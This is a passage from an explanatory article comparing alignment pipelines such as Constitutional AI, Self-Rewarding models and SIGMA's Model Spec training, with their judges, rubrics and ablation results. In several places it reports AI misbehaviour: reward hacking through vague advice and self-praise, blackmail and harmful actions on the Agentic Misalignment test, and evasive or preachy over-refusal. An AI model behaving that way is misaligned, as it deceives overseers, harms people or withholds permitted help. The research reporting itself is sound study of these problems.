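averaged over both orders of presentation. The program then draws several principles at random, and the one with the largest $|s_p|$ determines which response counts as better.

Suppose A is brief and B includes a safety warning. The principle on brevity favours A with $s_p = 0.4$, and the one on avoiding harm favours B with $s_p = -1.5$. B wins, but A would have won if the second value had been $-0.3$. The outcome depends on how confident the model is under each principle, and nobody has to rank the principles. By contrast, SIGMA's Model Spec has an explicit order, with safety first, ethics second and helpfulness third.

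The researchers also wrote an opposite for each principle, so that the reward model would learn to follow prohibitions. Even negating a principle required a choice. The opposite of "Concise" describes a response that avoids answering the question directly, but it could just as well have described a long-winded one.

The researchers made further choices for the reinforcement learning stage. The program draws three principles for each prompt, but they made it favour "Consistent Reasoning" for reasoning problems and "Ethical" for prompts meant to provoke harm. They also added bonuses for length and multilingual answers. These preferences and bonuses are coded rules, so someone who read only the list of principles would not know about them.

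In early SALMON runs, the model learned to score well by giving vague advice, praising its own answers and adding unrequested lessons after solving a problem. The researchers read the outputs and wrote a principle against each habit, which they report worked well. LLaMA-2-Chat was trained with ordinary RLHF, and its developers collected new human comparisons every week to keep the reward model up to date. SALMON replaced thousands of labels with three short principles, but people still had to read the outputs and decide which habits were faults.

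Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality graded by another model, while LLaMA-2-Chat scored 6.9 after training on about 1.4 million human preferences. A short text can therefore replace a very large number of preference labels, at least for the qualities that MT-Bench measures.

### SIGMA's five versions of a Model Spec

Zhang and colleagues trained with five versions of SIGMA's Model Spec to test how much a specification's content matters. The full version has eight principles in three chapters, on being safe, ethical and helpful. Before training, the model scored 76.6 on AgentHarm's benign tasks, which require the same tools as the harmful ones but have harmless goals.

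| Version | What the text contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values with reasons | All eight principles, each with an explanation and, usually, a short list of behaviours | Large fall in misalignment; benign score of 76.7 |
| Rules | The same eight principles, each with a long list of subrules and no explanation of values | Roughly the same as values with reasons |
| Titles only | The eight titles and the order of priority | Smaller fall in misalignment |
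| Safety only | Values with reasons, without the helpfulness chapter | Largest fall in misalignment; benign score of 66.8 |
| Helpfulness only | The helpfulness chapter alone | No useful effect on harmful tool use or power-seeking; weakest version on Agentic Misalignment |

The safety-only version lowered the model's benign score by about an eighth. Its text contains many reasons for caution, including the phrase "If in doubt, don't", and no comparably strong reasons to help. The decision to leave out a chapter on helpfulness therefore had much the same effect as an instruction to be less helpful, even though nothing in the text tells the model to do harmless tasks badly.

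This result is fairly strong because the rest of the pipeline still favoured helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues changed the text only while the model was writing and selecting answers for fine-tuning. The prompts and rubrics still came from the full Model Spec, so half of the prompts called for straightforward help and the rubrics rewarded it. Using a safety-only text from the beginning might cause a larger loss.

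The version that covered only helpfulness did not work in the other direction. It included one general sentence stating that respect for users' choices does not extend to assisting harmful conduct, but this was evidently too little. The best balance came from texts that covered both aims and explained how to handle conflicts between them.

The researchers conclude from the titles-only result that detailed explanations can help a model behave well in new situations. It is unclear whether the explanations or the detail mattered, because the rules version performed about as well as the explained version without giving the values behind its rules. The titles-only version also lacked the lists of behaviours and most of the words. The experiment therefore supports writing more than a title, but provides little evidence that reasons work better than rules. All five runs also started from the same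 model, Qwen3.6-27B, which might need less explanation than a weaker one.

### Rules, reasons and general principles

Rules and values can lead to different behaviour even if they produce similar benchmark scores. Suppose an office manager tells an assistant, "Let our suppliers know about the new address." SIGMA's rules version forbids external messages without explicit authorisation for each recipient, so the assistant should ask for a list of names. The values version has no such rule and tells the assistant to avoid irreversible harm, stay within its authority and work out what the person wants, so the assistant would probably send the emails.

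The rule is easier to check and makes the assistant's behaviour more predictable, though it is irritating in an office with 200 suppliers. With the reasons, the assistant can tell a change of address from a legal threat, but someone has to trust its judgement about which messages are risky.

Even a long list of rules leaves the model some interpretation to do. One rule in SIGMA's rules version requires the model to work from its best guess about what its principals (the people whose instructions it follows) currently want. Another requires it to ask before proceeding, instead of acting on its best guess, if it is unsure whether an action is sanctioned. The model can reconcile the two, for example by guessing about wishes and asking about permissions, but it has to work that out itself.

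In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained models with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power or in their own survival, although the principle mentions neither. This fits the finding that extra principles barely changed Constitutional AI's harmlessness scores. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. A capable model can learn much of the desired behaviour from one general sentence, but it relies on ideas about what is good for people that came from its earlier training.

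More recent work has focused on reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on documents that explain why a specification asks for certain behaviour. *Teaching Claude why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May, used conversations in which people ask for ethical advice. According to Zhang and colleagues, that training also made models harm others less often on Agentic Misalignment, a test that looks nothing like these conversations. Both lines of work suggest that explanations help a model apply a value in situations outside its training set. However, the SIGMA comparison is a reason not to assume that rules of equal length would do worse.

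### Who writes the text

The researchers running the experiments wrote the early specifications themselves. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way". Sun and colleagues brainstormed theirs, drawing on Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompts that improve performance. Each team described its principles as a research tool and called for a wider group to develop better ones.

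Researchers also reuse texts from other projects. Zhang and colleagues adapted SIGMA's Model Spec from Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and from the specifications in *Model Spec Midtraining*, then added the chapter on helpfulness. The published document has a placeholder for the model's name, which they replaced in their experiments with the name of a model from Alibaba's Qwen team. A pipeline at Apple thus trained an Alibaba model on values that Anthropic staff had largely written for Claude. The model generated its own training data, but the text behind that data drew on human writing that predated the project.

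Anthropic's constitution is mainly prose that explains the company's reasoning. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, is the principal author, and other staff wrote or revised parts. Anthropic also collected comments from Claude models. The company says Claude uses the document to generate training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that follow it and rankings of possible answers. This use is broader than in 2022, when Anthropic used its principles only to train for harmlessness.

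OpenAI staff write the company's Model Spec, which is revised regularly. The latest version is dated August 18, 2026. Much of it concerns whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a business using the model and an individual user want different things. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to train on this kind of text. A model reasons about the relevant parts of a safety specification before it answers. It then trains on that reasoning and those answers, with the specification removed, before going through reinforcement learning.

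A specification can also determine who makes later decisions. SIGMA's Model Spec ranks the organisation that trains and deploys the model above the businesses that build on it, and those businesses above users, but gives users some protections that businesses cannot override. The explanation is that those higher up have more context and accountability. This ranking is a political choice as well as a technical one, and it favours the kind of organisation that writes such documents, though many people would accept it as practical.

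### Public-input constitutions

Developers can also ask the public to choose the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. They turned the results into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's principles. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on their tests and performed about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question in positive terms rather than refuse.

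This process changes who writes the principles. Participants write and vote on statements, while the organisers choose the population, the question, the rule for counting votes and the final wording. The counting rule alone can reverse a decision. Suppose that 60 participants belong to one group and 40 to another, and that 80% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one want the assistant to decline medical questions. The proposal has $48 + 12 = 60$ supporters out of 100. It passes by simple majority but fails if the rule requires a majority in each group.

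A simple majority treats every participant equally, while requiring a majority in each group protects a minority from principles it dislikes. Neither rule is obviously right, and the model cannot derive the choice between them from the votes, so someone has to make it.

Public input may still make a constitution more legitimate, since more of the people who live with a system have a say in how it behaves. It also puts more human judgement behind the model, although a pipeline that trains on the opinions of 1,000 people uses no more human labels than one that trains on a list from four researchers.

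### What readers can learn from a specification

The best argument for publishing specifications is that people outside the project can then object to particular sentences. Bai and colleagues point out that developers cannot avoid choosing principles for a general AI system, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". A published specification puts at least some of those choices in the open. SIGMA's Model Spec, for example, forbids a model from undermining human oversight even if doing so would prevent someone else from causing much greater harm. The Spec acknowledges this cost and justifies accepting it on grounds of predictability.

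However, much of the text's meaning depends on words it does not define precisely. The same document protects "legitimate" oversight, and it allows safety to override helpfulness only if a conflict is real and "reasonably likely". Suppose a manager tells an assistant to delete activity logs that another department wants to keep. The assistant has to work out which of them is exercising legitimate oversight. Two readers could agree with every sentence of the Model Spec and still disagree about the logs. During training, the model's interpretation settles such cases, and each round of fine-tuning reinforces it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SIGMA amplifies the model's own interpretation and could reinforce flawed or narrow values in the text.

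How a pipeline uses the text also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a second baseline, modelled on the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, that answered without the text and then critiqued and revised its answer. It used the same Model Spec, prompts and starting model as the baseline that answered with the Model Spec in its context. On Agentic Misalignment, the critique-and-revision model had a harmful behaviour rate of 35.3%, against 11.6% for the other baseline. On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, where a lower score is better, it scored 26.0 and the other baseline 15.5. The starting model had scored 22.6.

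The critique-and-revision baseline may have done worse partly because it lacked Constitutional AI's reinforcement learning stage and used one long document instead of a set of short principles. Even so, two procedures using the same Model Spec produced one model that was more willing than the original to carry out harmful requests with tools and one that was less willing, although the increase is small enough to be noise. Predicting either model's behaviour would require knowing the procedure as well as the Model Spec.

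## Model judges and filters that decide which data is kept

Much of the process of training a model to follow a Model Spec consists of selecting which data to keep. A model judge scores each answer, but people usually write the rubric, set the minimum score for keeping an answer and decide how to handle ties.

### How scores become training data

Suppose a model has written four answers to the question "How long should I boil an egg?" A judge grades each answer out of 5 three times, and the program averages the grades. Using one invented rubric, the judge gives the highest grades to thorough, well-organised answers, while using another, it gives them to correct answers without padding.

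| Answer | Thoroughness rubric | Accuracy and brevity rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Six minutes for a soft yolk." | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| B: A correct guide of three paragraphs | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| C: A long guide that gives the wrong time | 4.33 | 2.00 |
| D: "It depends how you like it." | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Some pipelines pair the best answer with the worst and discard the others. The thoroughness rubric then produces the pair B over D, and the other rubric produces A over D. D ranks last under both rubrics, but training on the first pair favours long answers and training on the second favours short ones.

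Other pipelines keep every answer that meets a minimum score and use those answers for supervised fine-tuning. Under the thoroughness rubric, a minimum of 4 keeps B and C, so the model trains on a wrong cooking time. A minimum of 4.5 keeps only B. A minimum of 5 keeps no answers, so the question about eggs drops out of the training set. The choice of minimum can therefore change the mix of situations in the training set as well as the quality of the answers.

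Rules for handling ties matter most when the judge uses few distinct scores. If it gave all four answers to a prompt a score of 4, a pipeline that discards ties would lose the prompt. Picking an answer at random would keep the prompt but add noise. Picking the shortest would train the model towards shorter answers, even if the rubric never mentioned length.

The usefulness of the judge's scores can also depend on whether the model is trained on pairs of answers or on single answers. Yuan and colleagues tried fine-tuning on 11,254 additional answers that their judge had given a perfect score of 5. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so the extra data did not help. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored answers produced large gains.

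### The Self-Rewarding judge

The rubric for Self-Rewarding Language Models resembles the thoroughness rubric above. The model writes four responses to each prompt and grades each one three times. A response earns one point for each of these:

- It is relevant and gives some information.
- It covers a substantial part of the question.
- It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
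- It clearly comes from an AI assistant, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
- It suits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing extraneous.

No point explicitly requires the response to be true, although "expert knowledge" comes close, and none depends on whether the response could cause harm. Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation for future work. The fourth point also requires a particular voice, so a good answer written like a message from a friend would not earn it.

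The researchers first tried a rating prompt from an earlier project, which describes five levels of quality and has the judge choose one. They compared it with the additive rubric on Open Assistant responses that people had ranked, using a model fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers as the judge. The judge put 65.1% of pairs in the same order as people had when it used the additive rubric, but only 26.6% when it used the five-level prompt, and its five-level scores had a slightly negative correlation with the human rankings. The two prompts describe similar qualities, so the difference probably lies in how well the model could apply them. The researchers needed the human rankings to see which prompt worked better.

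Even with the better prompt, the judge needed further training. Open Assistant has human rankings but no scores out of 5 or explanations for such scores, so the fine-tuned model generated both. Yuan and colleagues kept an evaluation only if its scores agreed with the human ranking. They also discarded some evaluations with a score of 4, because the model gave that score most often. After training on the remaining 1,630 examples, the judge matched the human ranking on 78.7% of pairs.

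The model wrote every word of these examples, but human rankings determined which ones it learned from.

When the researchers left out the judging examples, the model did not always give a score in the required format, and the scores it gave were typically 4. Because responses with tied scores could not form a preference pair, the first round yielded only 541 pairs, compared with 3,964 from the same number of prompts with the examples. The loop still improved the model, but by much less.

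### Self-scored curation in instruction backtranslation

A judge can also filter text that people wrote for other purposes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took 502,133 passages from web pages and trained a model to write an instruction that each passage might answer. For a passage about the history of diamond cuts, it wrote a request to list the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era. Another model, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples, then rated each instruction-passage pair on the same five-point scale that later worked so badly for the Self-Rewarding judge.

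A minimum score of 4 kept 195,043 pairs (39%), and a minimum of 4.5 kept 41,821 (8%). Adding more unfiltered passages did not improve the trained model, but the model kept improving as the researchers added more data that scored at least 4.5.

The filter helped even though its judge was often wrong. One of the researchers labeled 250 pairs and rated a fifth of them high quality. In the first round, the judge selected only 9% of these good pairs, and 44% of its selections were good. In the second round, after the model had trained on its own selections, it selected 44% of the good pairs, and 52% of its selections were good. GPT-4 selected 92% of the good pairs, and 88% of its selections were good.

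Filtering with the judge more than doubled the share of good examples, from the 20% expected under random selection to about half. In this test, an example counted as good if one researcher thought it was.

A simpler rule removed many passages before the judge evaluated any. It accepted only passages of 600 to 3,000 characters, so no web example could teach the model to answer in a single sentence. Li and colleagues list this rule among their preprocessing steps, alongside the removal of duplicates and navigation text, but it still limits what a good answer can look like.

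### Constitutional AI's mixed preference model

The judge in Constitutional AI compares two responses instead of scoring them one at a time. It receives a conversation, a principle and the two responses, labeled A and B. Under one principle, it chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become training targets for the preference model.

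Using probabilities as targets gives confident verdicts more weight. To exactly match a target of 97% for A under the loss function for preference comparisons, a preference model must score A higher than the alternative by $\ln(0.97/0.03) \approx 3.5$. A target of 60% requires a gap of only about 0.4. Bai and colleagues found that these soft targets worked much better than recording each comparison as a win or loss.

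When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, so the targets were no longer soft. Models trained on them gave more extreme responses. The researchers tried limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, then settled on 40% to 60%. The judge still chose the winner, but the target difference between the two responses' scores could not exceed about 0.4.

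The preference model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of its data. It gives each response a single score for both qualities. No explicit rule sets how much helpfulness a model should give up to avoid a given harm. That trade-off presumably depends on the size of the two datasets, the confidence of their labels and how often they conflict.

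The human helpfulness labels also affect how the model handles harmful requests. If people have consistently preferred informative answers, the preference model may favour a reply that explains its objection over a vague refusal, even when the refusal scores better on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but they excluded human labels for harmlessness to show that the technique worked without them.

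The researchers tested model judges on 438 comparisons that the researchers had written and ranked themselves. Models already chose the preferred response well over 90% of the time on 221 older comparisons, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mainly about subtle harms. In some of these, they ranked an evasive reply below one that was both harmless and helpful. A judge that preferred evasion would have scored badly on those comparisons, although a more cautious developer might have agreed with it.

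Large models that reasoned step by step judged responses nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is good evidence that the large models could recognise what the researchers meant by harmless, but it does not show whether people outside the team would have ranked the responses the same way.

### SIGMA's two rewards

SIGMA leaves more to the model, which writes the criteria as well as applying them. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the rubric reward is the share of the prompt's $M$ criteria that the response meets:

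$$R_{\mathrm{rubric}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j(x,y),$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The judge considers each criterion in a separate call and ignores the others.

The spec reward measures agreement with the Model Spec. The program splits the document into 11 sections, made up of its eight principles and three chapter introductions. The judge first decides which sections are relevant. If $A$ is the set of relevant sections and $a_s$ is 1 when the response adheres to section $s$, then

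$$R_{\mathrm{spec}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A} a_s(x,y), \qquad R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{rubric}}(x,y)\cdot R_{\mathrm{spec}}(x,y).$$

The reward in reinforcement learning is the product $R$, so full marks on the rubric can't make up for a complete failure on the Model Spec. A response that met every rubric criterion but violated every relevant section of the Model Spec would get 0, whereas averaging the two rewards would give it 0.5.

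The number of criteria the model writes about a mistake affects how much reward an answer loses for making it. In the ecological monitoring example, each version of the task has six criteria. One sample answer keeps the old data without permission and fails four of them, which leaves a rubric reward of 0.33 if it meets the other two. An overcautious answer to the other version deletes data that the assistant was allowed to keep and fails two criteria, which leaves 0.67. Unauthorised retention therefore loses twice as much reward as needless deletion, mainly because several criteria cover nearly the same error. The rubrics mark some criteria as hard failures, but the formula gives every criterion equal weight.

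Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule when they select answers for supervised fine-tuning. The model writes 16 candidates for each prompt, and the program removes any that do not fully satisfy the Model Spec. It keeps the remaining candidate with the highest rubric reward and breaks ties at random. If no candidate is left, it drops the prompt.

The strict rule and the product can favour different responses given the same verdicts from the judge. Suppose response P meets all six criteria but violates one of eight relevant sections, while response Q violates no sections but meets only four criteria. The strict rule keeps Q. The product gives P a reward of $1 \times 7/8 = 0.88$ and Q a reward of $4/6 \times 1 = 0.67$, so reinforcement learning favours P.

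### SIGMA's three verifiers

SIGMA also uses the model to filter training tasks. After a program confirms that a task pair has the right format, the model runs three checks:

- Self-consistency: the sample good response must meet every criterion in its rubric, and each sample bad response must fail the criteria that it was written to fail.
- Model Spec adherence: no criterion may contradict the Model Spec, and the sample good response may not violate it.
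- Difficulty: the model answers the prompts without seeing the Model Spec, and at least one answer must fail a criterion. This removes pairs that the model already handles well.

If a pair fails, the model receives an explanation and can revise the pair a limited number of times.

The researchers decided what the verifier should do when it is unsure. They instruct it to count a criterion as a contradiction only if a response would have to breach the Model Spec to meet it, and they add, "When genuinely unsure, answer that the rubric adheres." They also bar it from using the sections on helpfulness to object to a criterion that requires declining a request or seeking authorisation. An earlier filter, which removes repetitive scenarios, has the opposite default and drops a scenario when in doubt. Changing either default would change which tasks are kept, even with the same Model Spec and the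 same model.

The difficulty check also depends on the model's own standard, because a task is kept if the model fails criteria that it wrote itself. A task on which the model behaves badly but still meets those criteria would look easy, and the pipeline would probably discard it.

### SIGMA's results and ablations

The full method substantially improved the model on tests that other models graded. The table also includes two ablations (runs that leave out part of the method) and the comparison with STAR-1, the curated safety dataset. Better results have lower harmful scores, lower misalignment and higher benign scores.

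| Training | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, benign tasks | Agentic Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1% |
| SIGMA, supervised fine-tuning | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8% |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 76.9 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, spec reward only | 26.7 | 78.1 | 16.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no verification or refinement | 14.4 | 74.0 | 20.3% |
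| STAR-1 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 27.2% |

The result on Agentic Misalignment is far outside the margin of error. The AgentHarm result is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap slightly (22.6 ± 5.0 for the starting model and 14.8 ± 4.2 for supervised SIGMA). The model's benign score stayed level, and it refused 0.8% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2% before, so SIGMA did not simply make it refuse more. However, much of the improvement depends on the model reasoning before it acts. With reasoning turned off, the fine-tuned model's misalignment rate was 38.4%.

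Training on the spec reward alone raised the AgentHarm score from 22.6 to 26.7. That increase could be noise, but the gap between 26.7 and the full reward's 14.9 is too large to dismiss. The rubric reward alone lowered the AgentHarm score to 16.1, but Zhang and colleagues report that it was ineffective on Agentic Misalignment. The two rewards seem to address different failures.

The spec judge may add little by itself because it rejects so few answers. In a pilot experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer a sample of simpler prompts with the Model Spec in its context. Every answer satisfied the spec judge, so they dropped this filter from one of their baselines. Either the answers were all good or the judge was too lenient. A rubric written for one situation gives the judge something more specific to check.

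Removing verification and refinement more than doubled the misalignment rate, from 9.0% to 20.3%. For this run, the researchers used the first correctly formatted version of each task, before the model had received any feedback. The whole increase came from the blackmail scenario, one of three in the test, where the rate rose from 26.7% to 61.0%. Leaks and lethal choices stayed at or near zero. The harmful score on AgentHarm barely changed.

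Blackmail rates also varied widely, from 3.0% to 21.7%, between supervised runs with different amounts of data. The published intervals cover the sampling of test cases but not the differences between training runs, so a repeat might show a smaller effect. The ablation still suggests that a model can improve its own training tasks by checking them, but it cannot separate the benefit of rejecting bad tasks from the benefit of rewriting them.

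### What models decided and what researchers designed

| Pipeline | Decided by the model | Designed by the researchers | Human judgements reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Scores, and the text of the judging examples | Five-point rubric, best-worst pairs, removal of ties | Open Assistant rankings |
| Instruction backtranslation | A rating for each instruction and passage | Rating scale, thresholds, length limits | 3,200 top-ranked Open Assistant answers |
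| Constitutional AI | The less harmful response, and a probability | 16 judging principles, limits on probabilities, mixture of data | 135,296 helpfulness comparisons |
| SIGMA | Criteria, verdicts, relevant sections, accepted tasks | Judge and verifier prompts, equal weights, product, strict rule for fine-tuning | Those behind the post-trained starting model |

In the three older pipelines, the model makes many narrow decisions under a few general rules. For example, nobody at Meta scored the 502,133 web passages, but raising the score threshold from 4 to 4.5 removed more than 150,000 of them.

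SIGMA differs because the model also writes the criteria. The researchers asked for five to eight criteria per prompt, so the 14,274 training prompts should have between about 71,000 and 114,000. No person wrote these criteria, and probably no one read them all. Some only restate the Model Spec for a particular situation, but others add requirements, such as that the ecological assistant describe the structure of its analysis. In adding these, the model specified values itself, although it worked from the researchers' instructions about what a good rubric contains.

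### Length, inconsistency and self-preference

Judges often give longer answers higher scores. Average response length grew from 1,092 to 2,552 over Yuan and colleagues' three models. Some of this growth may be intended, because the rubric gives a point for comprehensive answers. But answers still got longer even though the rubric's last point is for having nothing extraneous. The researchers note that length may have contributed to the better results, some of which were judged by GPT-4. They also preferred the later models' answers in their own blind comparison on 50 prompts. This makes it less likely that the gains were only a quirk of GPT-4, though people can favour long answers too.

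A judge can also score the same response differently when it grades it again, so the Self-Rewarding judge grades each response three times. Suppose the random error in each grade is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.6, and one response is truly better than another by 0.5. A single round of grading would put the two in the wrong order about 28% of the time, and averaging three grades would lower that to about 15%. Averaging does not reduce a consistent preference for length, because that preference shifts all three grades in the same direction.

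A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the options. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare models in both orders and recorded a tie when the verdicts conflicted. A more serious inconsistency arises when a judge's verdict depends too little on its rubric, as in Bagaria and colleagues' experiment with reversed rubrics.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. It does less damage when all the candidates come from the judge itself. If every answer about boiling eggs gained 0.3 points, the best-worst pair would still be B over D, but a threshold of 4.5 would now admit C, which gives the wrong cooking time. A more subtle form of self-preference would favour the candidate most typical of the model, which could change the pairs too.

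For this reason, the judge used to train a model should not also evaluate it. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B for all the judging during training but had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade the safety tests. There is no particular reason to expect these graders to favour Qwen's style, though they could share some of its biases, since developers train models on overlapping text and often on each other's outputs.

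The Self-Rewarding experiments give a rough idea of how much human feedback a judge needs. The 1,630 examples raised agreement with people by 13.6 percentage points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. Replacing the rating prompt had raised it by 38.5 points. The teams measured their judges' quality with between 250 and 541 human-labeled examples or comparisons. Hundreds of human judgements can therefore reveal a bad judge, and a better prompt may fix much of the problem. None of these teams varied the number of examples, so the minimum is unknown. A judge of medical advice or legal threats could need many more examples, from people with rarer expertise.

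### Whether a self-judge only repeats its own errors

A natural objection is that a model cannot correct itself with its own judgement. If it has wrongly learned that an egg needs 20 minutes to boil, it will give that answer and then rate it as correct.

A small calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, each of which is good with probability $p$, independently. When exactly one is good, the judge picks it with probability $a$. The selected answer is then good with probability

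$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a = p + 2p(1-p)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $a = 0.7$, selection raises the share of good answers from 40% to just under 50%. With $a = 0.3$, it lowers the share to about 30%. A judge that is poor overall can still raise the share if it does better than chance when the model's own answers differ in quality. If the model never writes a good answer, then $p = 0$ and selection can't raise the share, however accurate the judge is.

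The objection therefore holds for consistent errors but not for occasional ones. A model that usually gives the correct cooking time can learn to make fewer mistakes. If it consistently gives the same wrong time, it will at best stay as it was, and it will get worse if it favours answers that match the error.

The judge in instruction backtranslation made many mistakes, but training on the examples it selected improved the model. The Self-Rewarding judge agreed slightly more with human rankings after each round, without being given new judging examples. Crowdworkers preferred Constitutional AI's models to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness, although they had also been instructed to favour less evasive answers. In SIGMA, the gains came entirely from Qwen's verdicts on its own work, and graders from other companies confirmed them.

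There is also evidence that a training loop can reinforce errors. The Self-Rewarding models' responses kept getting longer, and the models improved little at mathematics, where a judge that cannot solve a problem may not identify the right answer. Bai and colleagues attributed their models' preachy replies to training for too long against a preference model that rewarded such replies.

SIGMA has more internal checks than the other pipelines, but the same model writes the tasks, the rubrics and the sample answers, then verifies and grades them. If it misreads the Model Spec in the same way each time, all three verifiers will pass the result. For example, if it interpreted "legitimate" oversight as whatever the most senior person in a scenario wants, it would write rubrics on that basis, and its good responses would meet them. The check on Model Spec adherence would find no contradiction, because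 the judge would make the same mistake. An outside grader would notice only if a test included a senior person whose orders an assistant should question.

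## Human judgement inherited from pretraining and earlier models

A model judge's earlier training affects how it applies every rubric, and people shaped much of that training. A pipeline that collects no human labels may therefore rely on labels that people gave years earlier, for a different purpose and often at a different company. Those labels can influence the pipeline through the model that training starts from, or through another model that generates some of the data. The human text used in pretraining also contains judgements, even where nobody labeled it.

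| Pipeline | Starting point of the trained model | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A pretrained model | An assistant trained on human feedback wrote the answers and revisions |
| SELF-ALIGN | LLaMA-65b, a base model | 910 examples about the model's identity came from the Vicuna chatbot project |
| Self-Rewarding | Llama 2 70B, a base model | Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts |
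| SIGMA | Qwen3.6-27B, a post-trained model | None |

The only pipeline here that takes nothing from another model starts from a finished assistant.

### How a starting model keeps its habits

The reinforcement learning objective used in RLHF has an exact solution. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$, then for any two answers A and B the best possible model $\pi^*$ satisfies

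$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

Training adds the judge's preference to the starting model's preference. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Answer A gives the correct figure, and answer B gives the same figure but also suggests asking a pharmacist. The starting model writes B nine times as often as A. If the judge's rubric covers only accuracy, both answers get the same score, so the trained model still writes B nine times as often, even though nobody on the project decided that it should mention pharmacists. To make the two answers equally likely, the judge would have to score A higher than B by $\beta \ln 9$, or about $2.2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

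Real training only approximates this solution, but selecting answers for fine-tuning has a similar effect. SIGMA breaks ties between its best candidates at random, so the selected answer usually reflects the starting model's most common habit.

### The assistants behind Constitutional AI and SIGMA

Human judgements about helpfulness influence Constitutional AI before the first critique, because the assistant that writes the revisions has already learned from human comparisons. Sun and colleagues point out that self-critique needs this kind of prior training, unlike their own method.

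Bai and colleagues also chose which human judgements to leave out. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. They trace this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. If they had started from that assistant, the new model would probably have inherited its evasiveness along with its harmlessness.

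Older human judgements may have entered through the preference model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies collect and use alignment data, reports that Anthropic first trained its earlier reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with up-votes as the signal of preference. Bai and colleagues say they followed the same earlier process for Constitutional AI. If that process included this first step, people who voted on forum posts also slightly influenced how the assistant behaves.

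Zhang and colleagues designed SIGMA for a post-trained model that can already reason, because the model has to design tasks, check them and judge answers. Before SIGMA training, Qwen3.6-27B rarely refused harmless requests, and it fully satisfied 91.5% of prompts on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Qwen's developers had therefore already largely determined when the model should help and how closely it should follow instructions. The model's high initial rate on Agentic Misalignment also came from this earlier training.

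Zhang and colleagues call Qwen3.6-27B their "base model", meaning the model they start from. The term usually means a model trained only to predict text, and readers who take it that way would greatly underestimate how much human judgement SIGMA inherits.

### The chat model that writes Self-Rewarding's prompts

Yuan and colleagues started from a base model but used a fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat 70B to write the new prompts, which they say saved time. They also used Claude 2, another post-trained model, to help decide when to end training.

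*Llama 2* (2023) describes the human labels used to train Llama 2-Chat. Meta collected 27,540 written demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, and also used public datasets. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, following separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. The developers excluded any safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer safer responses. Llama 2-Chat's alignment therefore reflects both the annotators' labels and the developers' judgement about which labels to trust.

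It is unclear how much of this reaches the Self-Rewarding model. Llama 2-Chat writes the new prompts, but DPO trains the model only on the answers, so the model never learns to imitate Llama 2-Chat's sentences. Llama 2-Chat still determines what the prompts are about, within the limits set by the examples it is shown. A chat model with heavy safety training might write few requests that test safety, which would leave the new model with little practice at handling them.

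Yuan and colleagues checked whether their own three models could take over the job of writing new instructions. They gave each model 30 generation prompts and read the results. All three wrote new instructions every time, although the later two tended to go on and answer them. The helper is therefore probably replaceable, but the effect of replacing it is unknown because they did not retrain with prompts from their own models.

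### How far SELF-ALIGN starts from scratch

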